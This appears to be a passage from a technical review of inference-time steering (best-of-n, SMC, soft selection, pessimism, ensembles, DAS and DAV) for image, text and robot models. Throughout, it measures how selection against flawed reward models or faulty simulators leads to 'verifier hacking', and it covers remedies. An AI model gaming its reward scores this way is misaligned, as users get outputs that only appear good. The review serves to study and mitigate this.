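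As random search used more computation, the Inception Score improved, but the images lost variety and eventually collapsed toward a few types. Ma and colleagues called this verifier hacking. The two local searches also raised the Inception Score but kept more of the variety. This fits their design, since they stay close to a random starting point.

However, the loss of variety can occur without any error in the score. Even with a perfect rating of how clearly a picture shows a dog, best-of-n would favour the most typical dogs. The score measures individual images, while FID measures the whole set. The loss doesn't matter to a user who wants one clear picture of a dog, but someone generating thousands of images to train another model would get too little variety.

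Variety can also suffer when the forecasts for unfinished images are wrong. In *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) steered a model of handwritten digits toward a chosen mixture, so they knew how often each digit should appear. Gradient guidance based on the current guess at the finished image produced the most common digit far too often. Their own method trains a network to draw many possible finished images from one noisy state, then uses those samples to estimate the gradient of the value function. Drawing more samples at each step took more computation but brought the digits closer to the requested proportions. Both methods used the same score, so the first method's error came from its forecasts.

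### When one judge scores another's choices

Ma and colleagues ran searches with several scores and rated the results of each search with the other scores to find out what each score misses. They used FLUX.1-dev, a model that generates images from text, on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. The aesthetic score predicts how people would rate an image's appearance, without using the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the text. A fourth search used the average of each image's ranks on these two scores and ImageReward. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in any search, graded the final images from 0 to 100. Random search chose from about 96 images per prompt.

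| Score used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for attractive images made them match the text less well, and searching for images that matched the text made them less attractive. Both losses were only 2 or 3 per cent, and Gemini graded the images higher after every search. Ma and colleagues suggest that the damage stays small because every candidate is an ordinary output of the base model. They contrast this with fine-tuning on the same scores, which can ruin individual images.

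The aesthetic score did more harm on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether objects have the right colours, shapes, textures and positions. Choosing from about 64 images by aesthetic score lowered five of the six results. Texture fell the most, from 0.629 to 0.583, while spatial relations improved from 0.243 to 0.259. Searching with ImageReward improved all six. Selecting by aesthetic score therefore helped on one benchmark and hurt on another, depending on whether the user wanted an appealing picture or one that followed the prompt exactly.

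These cross-checks compare no search with one large search, so they can't show whether quality peaked at an amount in between. Ma and colleagues did vary the amount of search for the combined score on DrawBench, and the results kept improving with more search.

### Robots and a faulty simulator

The robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, because the researchers chose the simulator's errors themselves. Their 60 tasks include handing over a soda can and placing a frying pan, with rules about how to grasp objects and what the robot must not touch. At each decision, the robot considered up to 75 candidate movements. The simulator that scored them had one of three faults: it placed objects in slightly wrong positions, predicted that the arm would respond too weakly to commands, or predicted that it would respond too strongly. The researchers ran each task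 ten times for every combination of fault and number of candidates.

| Candidates and simulator | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75, no fault | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| 75, wrong object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Even with a faulty simulator, choosing from 75 candidates was on average slightly better than taking the first one. Safe completion rose from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent across the three faults. But the faults removed much of the benefit, especially for safety. A correct simulator more than halved the violations, while the faulty ones lowered them by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

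Performance fell more sharply in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving a simulated human, with the arm predicted to respond too strongly, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent and increased violations from 10 to 18 per cent. When the researchers extended the test from 10 to 18 runs per task, the same increase in candidates reduced safe completion from 77 to 64 per cent. But the predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so this isn't a clear case of the score rising while quality falls.

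Khattar and colleagues state that they picked these examples after seeing the results. This matters most for single tasks with only ten runs each. In the soda task, for example, successes fell from five out of ten to one out of ten. If a task's true success rate were 30 per cent in both sets of ten runs, a fall at least that large would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Across 60 tasks and three faults, a few such falls are likely to appear by chance.

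The frying-pan task gives clearer evidence because the same movements were scored in two simulators, one correct and one with objects in the wrong positions. When the incorrect simulator was used to select movements, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the score from the correct simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always succeeded when the correct simulator was used instead.

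Khattar and colleagues also counted "missed unsafe choices", in which the faulty simulator predicted no violation but the chosen movement broke a safety rule in the correct simulator. These differ from cases where the faulty simulator predicts a violation and the program accepts it because the movement makes enough progress on the task. A stricter safety rule would prevent those accepted violations, but not ones the simulator fails to predict.

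To isolate the missed violations, the researchers returned to saved decisions from the 40 easier tasks, with wrong object positions. They discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, then chose the remaining one with the best task score. This rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times when it used the first 5 candidates at each decision, and 161 times when it used all 75. Each count is probably only about 1 per cent of the decisions, since the 60 tasks together provided about 20,000.

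The way the researchers counted may explain part of this increase. With five candidates, no movement looked safe under the rule at 268 decisions, which they left out. With 75 candidates, at least one always did, so the 75-candidate count includes some difficult situations that the five-candidate count excludes. For the other two faults, the researchers avoided this problem by counting the movements the robot actually made. Missed unsafe choices still rose, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

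Khattar and colleagues report that Bakshi and Bose (2026) found larger losses with learned scores. Using rewards learned from human preferences to plan a robot's movements reportedly reduced the true result by up to 76 per cent, and best-of-n with such a reward could do worse than taking a single action.

### Evidence from sequential Monte Carlo

Most of these measurements concern best-of-n rather than SMC. The robot experiments are closer to SMC because the program makes a new choice every five control steps, much as SVDD keeps the best candidate at each step. One choice from 75 candidates moves the robot at most 3.3 nats from its usual behaviour, but an episode can include 40 choices, for a total of up to 133 nats. Small errors in the score therefore have many more chances to affect the result than with a single choice.

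Search over paths, Ma and colleagues' method of adding fresh noise to partly denoised images, is closer to SMC because it scores unfinished images and copies the best. Unlike SMC, it always keeps the highest-scoring candidates and uses no weights to correct earlier choices. With the aesthetic score as its target, it raised that score to 6.31 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.70, while random search reached 6.38 and 0.69. Gemini's grade was also slightly lower than for random search, at 85.86 against 86.04. Search over paths seems to have optimised the aesthetic score a little less than random search did, which brought slightly less benefit and slightly less harm.

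The number of candidates is also a poor measure of how strongly different methods optimise. Potaptchik and colleagues report that a single image steered with their method scored higher than the best of 1,000 unsteered images on several reward models. A value of n that is safe for best-of-n therefore can't be taken as a safe number of particles for a method that steers every step.

Some of the SMC experiments in earlier sections did include an independent measure. When Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM toward toxic text with 16 completions per particle, doubling the particles raised the toxicity rate according to both the steering classifier and a held-out one. The increase was more than twice as large according to the steering classifier, so the score exaggerated the gain. In similar experiments by Dang and colleagues, adding particles made the text less natural, though best-of-n selection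 at the end may explain part of that decline.

The most obvious failure appeared in Wang and colleagues' perplexity tests of FK steering, where some samples were strings of word fragments and years. They show only a few samples and don't measure how the share of such text changes with the number of particles. Low perplexity is a poor definition of good writing, so a sampler that matched its target more closely could produce even more of this text.

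## What reduces exploitation, and at what price?

The simplest way to limit the damage from a flawed score is to select less strongly. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of outputs are worthless but get the top score of 1, and every other output's score equals its quality. Best-of-n gives a quality of 0.822 with ten candidates but 0.076 with 256, so a user who knew how many candidates to use would avoid nearly all of the loss.

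### Selecting less strongly

Soft best-of-n draws a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so λ limits the strength of selection however many candidates the program generates. In the 1 per cent example with unlimited candidates, the best λ is 11, at which 10 per cent of the results are worthless and the average quality is 0.818. That is no better than best-of-10, but with λ fixed at 11, a large n no longer ruins the output.

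Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which needs only one setting, μ. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more output than that number, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If u is an output's rank among the base model's outputs, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, the rank of the result has the density

(μu + 1) e^{μ(u−1)}.

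Tilting the ranks with strength λ gives a density proportional to e^{λu}, which has almost the same shape as the best-of-Poisson density. When the two distributions have the same average rank, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson can therefore approximate the tilted distribution over ranks with little computation, but a stronger tilt takes more computation, as it does with best-of-n. In the example, quality falls from 0.815 with an average of ten candidates to 0.077 with an average of 256.

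All these methods need the right setting. HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the hacking threshold, where expected quality peaks. It starts from a sample of outputs that have both proxy scores and true-quality labels. It converts the scores to ranks, which gives an estimate of Q(u), the average quality at rank u, and then finds the setting at which the slope of expected quality is zero. For best-of-n, the equation is

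∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the 1 per cent example, the solution is n = 9.5, halfway between the two best values, 9 and 10. For Best-of-Poisson, the average of Q(u) × (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)) over the returned outputs must be zero. For soft best-of-n with many candidates, the covariance between Q(u) and u must be zero among the returned outputs. Raising λ shifts probability toward higher-ranked outputs, which helps only while, among the outputs the program now returns, the higher-ranked ones are also better.

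Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy correct except at the top of its range, where they reversed it so that higher scores meant lower quality. With around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10 per cent higher quality than best-of-n, even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent of responses. They then trained small proxy models on preferences from a gold model. Where quality rose and then fell, the right setting kept it at its peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with quality, the best λ was zero, meaning no steering.

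HedgeTune can require many labelled outputs. In the 1 per cent example, there is a 37 per cent chance that a sample of 100 contains no worthless outputs, in which case HedgeTune would find no threshold. Rarer flaws require more labels. A flaw that affects one output in a million starts to lower quality at around 1,000 candidates, but finding a single case by random labelling takes about a million labels. Labelling mostly the highest-scoring outputs would take far fewer. HedgeTune also assumes that quality has only one peak, and it picks one setting for all prompts, although the threshold may differ between them.

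### Distrusting unfamiliar outputs

A reward model is least reliable on outputs that the base model rarely writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how much such outputs can gain from a high score. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, charges for the chi-square divergence from the base model p instead of the KL divergence. It looks for the distribution q that maximises

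(expected score under q) − (β/2) × χ²(q‖p),

where χ² is the average of q/p over outputs drawn from q, minus 1. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) × max(0, (r(x) − c)/β),

with the cut-off c chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below c have zero probability under q. Above c, the weight rises in a straight line, whereas the weights of the tilted distribution rise exponentially.

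Limiting the chi-square divergence limits how much selection can exploit the reward model's errors. If the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is ε², its average absolute error on outputs from q is at most √((χ² + 1) × ε²), where χ² is the divergence of q from the base model. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee when the errors have heavy tails.

To sample from q, the program generates n responses and uses their scores to estimate c. It then goes through the responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an ordinary response from the base model. In the 1 per cent example, the best β is 0.028, which puts the cut-off at 0.77. Worthless outputs make up 8 per cent of the results, and the average quality is 0.849. That is higher than best-of-n reaches at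 any n, or than exponential weights reach at any λ with unlimited candidates.

Huang and colleagues compare both methods with any reference way of answering, such as always giving a correct answer. Let C be the average, over the reference's answers, of how many times likelier the reference makes them than the base model does. If scores run from 0 to R, the quality that best-of-n loses relative to the reference is at most a constant times

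R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger set also includes more overrated ones. With a typical error of 0.05, it is 0.5 at n = 100 and 1.6 at n = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss really does grow like this. For the pessimistic algorithm, once n is large enough, the loss is at most a constant times

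√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β.

This limit doesn't depend on n. With the best β, it shrinks to a multiple of √(C × ε²), and no algorithm can guarantee much better given only the reward model's average error. Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", but they add in a footnote that its quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, because the guarantee only sets a minimum. Users also rarely know C and ε, which they need to set β correctly.

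In the main comparison, the small language model Phi-3-Mini answered mathematics and science questions, and four reward models chose among up to 8,192 answers. The table gives the change in accuracy from the base model, in per cent. The researchers used the best β for each pessimistic result.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
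|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the margins of error overlap in all except GSM8K with OASST, where it turned a loss into a gain of less than 1 per cent. With Llama-RM, there was no harm to prevent, and the algorithm made almost no difference. Replacing OASST with a better reward model improved accuracy far more than changing how the program used OASST's scores.

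Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative, because it holds back every unusual answer to the same degree whether or not the reward model is wrong about it. Their alternative, called caution, estimates the unfamiliarity of each response separately. They take the activity of one internal layer of the reward model as a target and train a small network to predict it on ordinary responses from the base model. The small network predicts well on responses like those in its training set and badly on others. The program then ranks candidates by

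score − κ × (squared prediction error),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Training requires prompts but no labels, and computing the error takes about as much computation as scoring the response.

The researchers trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct when selected from 512 candidates using the reward model alone, the penalty alone, or both combined.

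| Benchmark | Reward model | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. The combined method's accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent, 1.5 points higher than at n = 512, although the paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n. On the two harder benchmarks, the program did best when it returned the most familiar response without using the reward model.

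Some of the penalty's benefit probably comes from formatting. In the question about Sarah's laundry, the penalty moved the wrong answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000. That answer also lacked the required marker before its final number, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. The penalty would hardly change the score of a correctly formatted solution with a common arithmetic slip, because that solution would look familiar. It would also lower the score of a correct solution that used an unusual method.

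The penalty worked better with a larger share of the combined score and a smaller predictor. When Yu and colleagues varied the share on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5 per cent with a share of 0.2, 76.0 with 0.4 and 81.0 with 0.8, so a weak penalty barely helped. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's layer more accurately but gave lower accuracy on the task, at 78.4 to 80.2 per cent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 for the small ones. The researchers' explanation is that a very good predictor also predicts unusual responses well, so its error no longer reveals them. Predicting the output of a random network, an older technique from reinforcement learning, gave at most 74.9 per cent at n = 512.

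Both groups tested only finished responses. Using caution at SMC's intermediate checkpoints would require training the predictor on partial outputs, because these are all unusual inputs for a network trained only on complete ones.

### Combining scorers

Using several scorers that make different mistakes can also reduce exploitation. Suppose each of three scorers gives the top score to 1 per cent of all outputs by mistake, when those outputs are worthless, and scores the rest correctly. If their mistakes are independent and the program uses the lowest of the three scores, only one output in a million wrongly gets the top score. Quality then peaks at around 1,000 candidates instead of ten. But if all three scorers share half their mistakes, quality peaks at only about 14 candidates.

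Averaging scores has the same limitation. If K scorers have errors of variance σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging three scorers reduces the variance by a third, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". For images, Ma and colleagues got a higher Gemini grade when their search averaged ranks from three scorers than when it used any single scorer. Using several scorers requires running each one on every candidate.

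*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* learns how much weight each scorer deserves. SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, gives an output x a probability proportional to

exp(ω₁s₁(x) + ω₂s₂(x) + … + ω_m s_m(x)).

Each s is either a reward model's score or the logarithm of the probability that a generative model gives to x. The weights ω can be negative and need not add up to one. The program generates candidates with the first model and chooses among them as in soft best-of-n, after subtracting log p₁ once because the candidates already follow that model's distribution. The researchers used 200 labelled questions to set the weights, adjusting them step by step to raise the average true quality of the chosen candidates.

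They first tested SLOP on multiple-choice questions about images, using an artificial score whose accuracy they could control. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered the questions, and its most likely answer was right 66.1 per cent of the time. As the score became less accurate, calibration reduced its influence, and the accuracy of the answers fell gradually toward what the model could achieve alone. When the score's accuracy fell below about 40 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, calibration made its weight negative. A high score then counted against an answer, and the accuracy of the answers rose again. HedgeTune can't do this because it never uses a λ below zero.

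In a second test, four small language models each generated up to 200 solutions to GSM8K problems, and all four models' probabilities served as scores. SLOP usually beat best-of-n with any single model's score or with the plain sum of the scores. When either of the two weakest models generated the solutions, SLOP gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5, the strongest model. With Gemma-3-1B as the generator, the weight was 33.9 for Phi-3.5 and −0.04 for Gemma itself. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a strong model to score a weak model's solutions. Phi-3.5 answers 81.5 per cent of the problems correctly by itself, and when it generated the solutions, every method improved on that only slightly.

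After calibration, choosing the candidate with the highest combined score worked even better than drawing one at random by weight. Weaker selection is useful when the score is poor, but misses some of the possible benefit once the score improves. The paper leaves the effect of correlated errors among the scorers to future work.

### Two remedies tested on robots

Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection and recalibrated scores on their robot tasks, with 75 candidate movements at each decision and the same three simulator faults. For soft selection, they divided the scores by their typical spread and tried four values of λ. For each fault, the table compares one of the better values with always choosing the highest-scoring movement. Results are percentages of episodes.

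| Simulator fault | λ | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 2 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

Soft selection improved both measures under all three faults, but no single λ was best in every case. With λ = 0.5, selection was so weak that most of the benefit over an unsteered robot disappeared. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes and has a sampling error of about two points. Picking λ after seeing the results is also subject to the winner's curse, so the true gains are probably smaller.

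It is also unclear whether soft selection works by correcting for the simulator's faults. With a correct simulator, taking the highest score gave 49.8 per cent safe completion, which is lower than the rate for soft selection with two of the faulty simulators. The simulator predicts only five control steps ahead, so even when it is correct, movements that score well can cause trouble later. Soft selection may help with that problem too. Running soft selection with the correct simulator would separate the two explanations.

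For calibration, the researchers followed SLOP in changing the relative weights of the safety and progress scores, and chose the weights that gave the highest scores in the undisturbed simulator. They tested soft selection on the hardest tasks with a simulated human, with the arm predicted to respond too strongly. It completed 43 of 50 episodes safely and broke a rule in two with the new weights, compared with 34 and six with the original weights.

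The improvement mostly disappeared across the full set of tasks. For the same fault, on 57 tasks that the researchers had not used to fit the weights, safe completion rose from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent and violations fell from 5.4 to 4.4 per cent. When the simulated arm was too weak, calibration made both measures worse. When the simulated object positions were wrong, it increased safe completions but also violations, even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the same tasks they used for evaluation. New weights can't help when the simulator predicts no violation for a dangerous movement, because that movement then gets the same safety score as a safe one. Calibration also requires access to a correct simulator, and a robot with that access would not need the faulty one.

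### Tempering the sampler

The remedies so far change the final score or how strongly the program follows it. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, change the sampler. Their method, DAS, short for diffusion alignment as sampling, is a form of SMC for images. As Kim and colleagues describe it, each round resembles one of the twisted diffusion sampler, with gradient-guided proposals that the weights correct. The main addition is tempering, which multiplies each intermediate score by a factor γ that rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), the purpose is to reduce the bias from inaccurate value estimates when the image is still very noisy. Leaving out the correction for the proposal, the potential at step t is

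Gₜ = exp(λγₜrₜ) / exp(λγₜ₋₁rₜ₋₁).

Tempering protects a small population from errors in the scores of partial outputs. In the earlier example, an intermediate score overrates one of four equally good particles by a factor of 50, which gives a 79 per cent chance that all four survivors are copies of it. With γ = 0.25 at that checkpoint, the factor falls to 50^0.25, or about 2.7, and the chance falls to 5 per cent. At least one other particle then usually survives until the image is clearer and the scores are more accurate.

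Tempering does not correct an error in the final score. The potentials still multiply to exp(λr), because γ equals 1 at the end, so DAS converges to the same tilted distribution as ordinary SMC. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which uses DAS for a different purpose, states this limit. In the 1 per cent example, no tempering schedule changes the share of worthless outputs in that distribution. If λ is too high, a sampler that needs fewer particles to approach the target also needs fewer to reach the bad result.

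The paper's title describes alignment "without reward over-optimization". Kim and colleagues use "over-optimization" to mean that the score used for steering rises while the variety of the images and their ratings on other scores fall. They attribute this to fine-tuning methods that concentrate on a few high-scoring images. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) gives the same explanation. Kim and colleagues report that DAS matched or exceeded the scores reached by fine-tuning while preserving variety and performance on the other scores. Sampling from the tilted distribution does prevent the outputs from collapsing further than the chosen λ implies, but the choice of λ still determines how much the output depends on errors in the score. DAS also requires a differentiable score and a gradient calculation at each step.

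### Checking with a score that steering did not use

Kim and colleagues' evidence comes from held-out scores, which are not used for steering. If the program selects images for their aesthetic score, for example, the researchers can check whether the images score lower on matching their prompts. This check takes little compute, and it catches errors in the steering score that the held-out scores don't share.

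A held-out score can miss mistakes that it shares with the steering score. Suppose each score equals the true quality plus an error, and that quality and both errors are normally distributed with variance 1. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, selection that raises the steering score by 2 raises true quality by 1 and the held-out score by 1 + ρ. The held-out score therefore measures the real gain correctly when the errors are independent and overstates it by half when their correlation is 0.5. When the errors are identical, the held-out score rises as much as the steering score and can't reveal any exploitation.

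Mistakes shared by two judges can even hide a collapse in quality. If a second judge in the 1 per cent example also gives the worthless outputs a score of 1, the average score from that judge keeps rising with n while quality collapses. Such overlap is likely when two reward models were trained on the same preference data or started from the same language model. Both may, for example, give higher scores to long and confident answers. Measuring variety doesn't solve this, because a varied set of outputs can still consist of mistakes.

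A held-out score also stops being held out once someone uses it to choose a setting. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as a judge, or a larger reward model, could supply the quality labels for HedgeTune. HedgeTune then picks the optimization strength at which that judge's ratings peak, which is too high if the judge shares some of the proxy's errors. Measuring the result with the same judge would not reveal the problem, so the final check needs a third measure.

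The most reliable checks don't depend on a learned judge. Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both checked answers to mathematics problems against known solutions, so a reward model's bias toward long answers couldn't affect the measurement. This check covers only the final answer, and faulty reasoning can still produce the right number. Huang and colleagues suggest checking whether whole proofs are correct, and they expect that their algorithm's advantage over best-of-n might be larger on that test.

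## When is steering better than fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights until its outputs score well without steering. With a KL penalty, the target is the same tilted distribution that SMC approximates by sampling. One draw from a perfectly fine-tuned model would be as good as an SMC run with unlimited particles. Fine-tuning requires extra computation once, during training, whereas steering requires it for every output.

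A mistake in the score would affect steering and fine-tuning equally if both reached this target. In practice, they miss it in different ways, and much fine-tuning has a different target because it leaves out the KL penalty.

### Steered and fine-tuned image models

Singhal and colleagues compared FK steering with three publicly available fine-tuned models. Two were fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one of which people preferred. The third, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, was fine-tuned with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a vision-language model's rating of how well each image matched its prompt as the score. For steering, the researchers used ImageReward and kept the best of four images. The table gives the GenEval results.

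| Model | Original, one image | Fine-tuned, one image | Original, best-of-4 | Original, FK with 4 | Fine-tuned, FK with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 (DDPO) | 0.441 | 0.437 | 0.546 | 0.549 | – |
| SD 1.5 (DPO) | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.575 |
| SDXL (DPO) | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.676 |

Steering also let a small model outscore a larger fine-tuned one. Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.629 when steered with four particles, while fine-tuned SDXL, with 2.6 billion, scored 0.581.

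These comparisons set the best of four images against a single image. Best-of-4 without resampling also beat the fine-tuned version of every model in the table, so most of the advantage comes from having several images to choose from. The fine-tuned models were also trained for other goals, and DPO slightly lowered SDXL's ImageReward, from 0.871 to 0.859. A model fine-tuned on ImageReward would have been a fairer comparison.

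The last two columns are a fairer comparison, because both models use four particles. The fine-tuned models score 2.9 points higher on SD 1.5 and 2.7 higher on SDXL. Those gaps are only slightly larger than the benchmark's sampling error, but the steered images from the fine-tuned models also scored higher on HPS, a separate model of human preferences. They scored slightly lower on ImageReward. DPO and steering therefore seem to improve different things, and a user with the resources for both may get better results by combining them than by using either alone.

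### Newer models

Fine-tuning has improved a lot since those models appeared. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training with variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of outputs, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with Flow-GRPO and reached 0.97 with TempFlow-GRPO.

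GenEval's checks are automatic, so developers can train on the same kind of check that the benchmark uses. If they do, a high GenEval score is weak evidence of better images in general. Steering could use such a checker too. If the base model had a 63 per cent chance of passing each prompt, best-of-4 with a perfect checker would pass 98 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower because some prompts are much harder than others, but fine-tuning's advantage may still be smaller than the difference in scores.

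Steering also produces large gains on newer models. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) steered the image model FLUX and generated 32 pictures of a rainy Tokyo street. Steering toward ImageReward raised the average score from 0.93 to 1.84, and steering toward PickScore, another model of human preferences, raised PickScore from 22.23 to 23.53. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. These figures don't show which method is better, because the models and prompts differ and *Steepest Guidance* used the best steering strength it found for that prompt and each score.

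### When does training pay for itself?

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Singhal and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds for an ordinary image and 8.1 seconds for a steered one, a difference of 5.7 seconds. Suppose that fine-tuning takes 1,000 GPU-hours and makes a single image as good as a steered one. The number of images at which the two methods cost the same is

1,000 × 3,600 / 5.7 ≈ 632,000.

Steering would take 1.6 GPU-hours for a researcher who wants 1,000 images, so the researcher should not fine-tune. For a service that makes 100,000 images a day, fine-tuning would save as much compute in a week as the training used.

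The break-even point depends heavily on the model and the training method. On SDXL, an ordinary image took 11.5 seconds and a set of four steered ones took 43.5, so the hypothetical 1,000 GPU-hours of training would be recovered after about 112,000 images. The survey mentions AWM, which matches Flow-GRPO's results and reportedly trains 8 to 24 times faster. Reducing the 1,000 GPU-hours by the same factor would lower the break-even point for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to between 26,000 and 79,000 images.

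The calculation leaves out failed training runs and the work of choosing settings, which can take more resources than the final run. Steering also needs some tuning, but trying a new setting takes minutes instead of days.

### Changing the objective

The 632,000 images must all share one objective. A company with ten objectives would need that many images for each, and it would have to train again whenever it replaced the base model. Some objectives, such as placing four objects in particular positions, apply to a single request, and training for those always takes more computation than it saves.

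Steering also makes it easier to change the strength, λ. Khalaf and colleagues point out that a program can change λ during generation, whereas fine-tuning requires a new model for each value. Being able to adjust λ helps when the right value is unknown, as it usually is with a flawed score.

Steering is also well suited to testing a model's rare behaviour. A researcher who wants to know what toxic text a model might write needs examples from that model, and fine-tuning it to write more toxic text would change the model being studied.

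### Waiting for an answer

A program can divide the particles among several processors, as Singhal and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion 2.1, so steering need not take four times as long as ordinary generation. This doesn't reduce the total computation.

Parallel generation helps less with chatbots, which usually display an answer while writing it. During steering, a program can safely show only the opening words that all the surviving particles share, because later resampling could remove any others. At 50 tokens per second, best-of-n keeps the user waiting ten seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer, while a fine-tuned model can show it immediately.

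### Training on the results of search

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* introduced DAV, which uses steering to produce training data. In each round, DAV first searches for high-scoring images. At every denoising step, it draws several candidates, guided by the gradient of the score if one is available, and selects among them by estimated value, much as SVDD does. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the resulting denoising paths more likely. The next round searches from the updated model, and after the last round the model can generate good images without search.

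Each round strengthens the steering. With perfect search and training, one round would replace the base distribution p with one proportional to p × exp(λr), and the next would tilt that result again, so the total strength after K rounds would be Kλ. In the example with four outputs, two rounds at λ = 1 would raise the probability of D from 5 per cent to 29 and then to 65. A variant called DAV-KL limits this by penalising moves away from the original model.

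The comparison of DAV with other methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and every method optimised the aesthetic score. DRaFT, one of the fine-tuning methods, passes the gradient of the score back through the denoising steps to the weights. DAS, the tempered form of SMC, leaves the weights unchanged. Variety is the average perceptual distance between images. None of the methods optimised ImageReward.

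| Method | Changes weights | Searches at each use | Aesthetic score | Variety | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | Yes | No | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | Yes | No | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | No | Yes | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV | Yes | No | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | Yes | No | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV with search | Yes | Yes | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

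DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score while keeping all of the base model's variety and improving ImageReward. This result is better evidence for steering than the GenEval comparison, because both methods optimised the same score. It also doesn't depend on overtrained models, since the researchers used the last DDPO and DRaFT checkpoints before over-optimisation.

DAV scored higher than DAS without searching at each use, but it lost some variety. Searching again with the trained model raised the aesthetic score to 9.18, while ImageReward stayed close to the base model's. Fine-tuning and steering on the same score add their strengths, so combining them also increases exposure to that score's errors. DAV can also train errors in the scores of partial images into the weights, because its search has no later step that divides them out.

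### How common can a flaw become?

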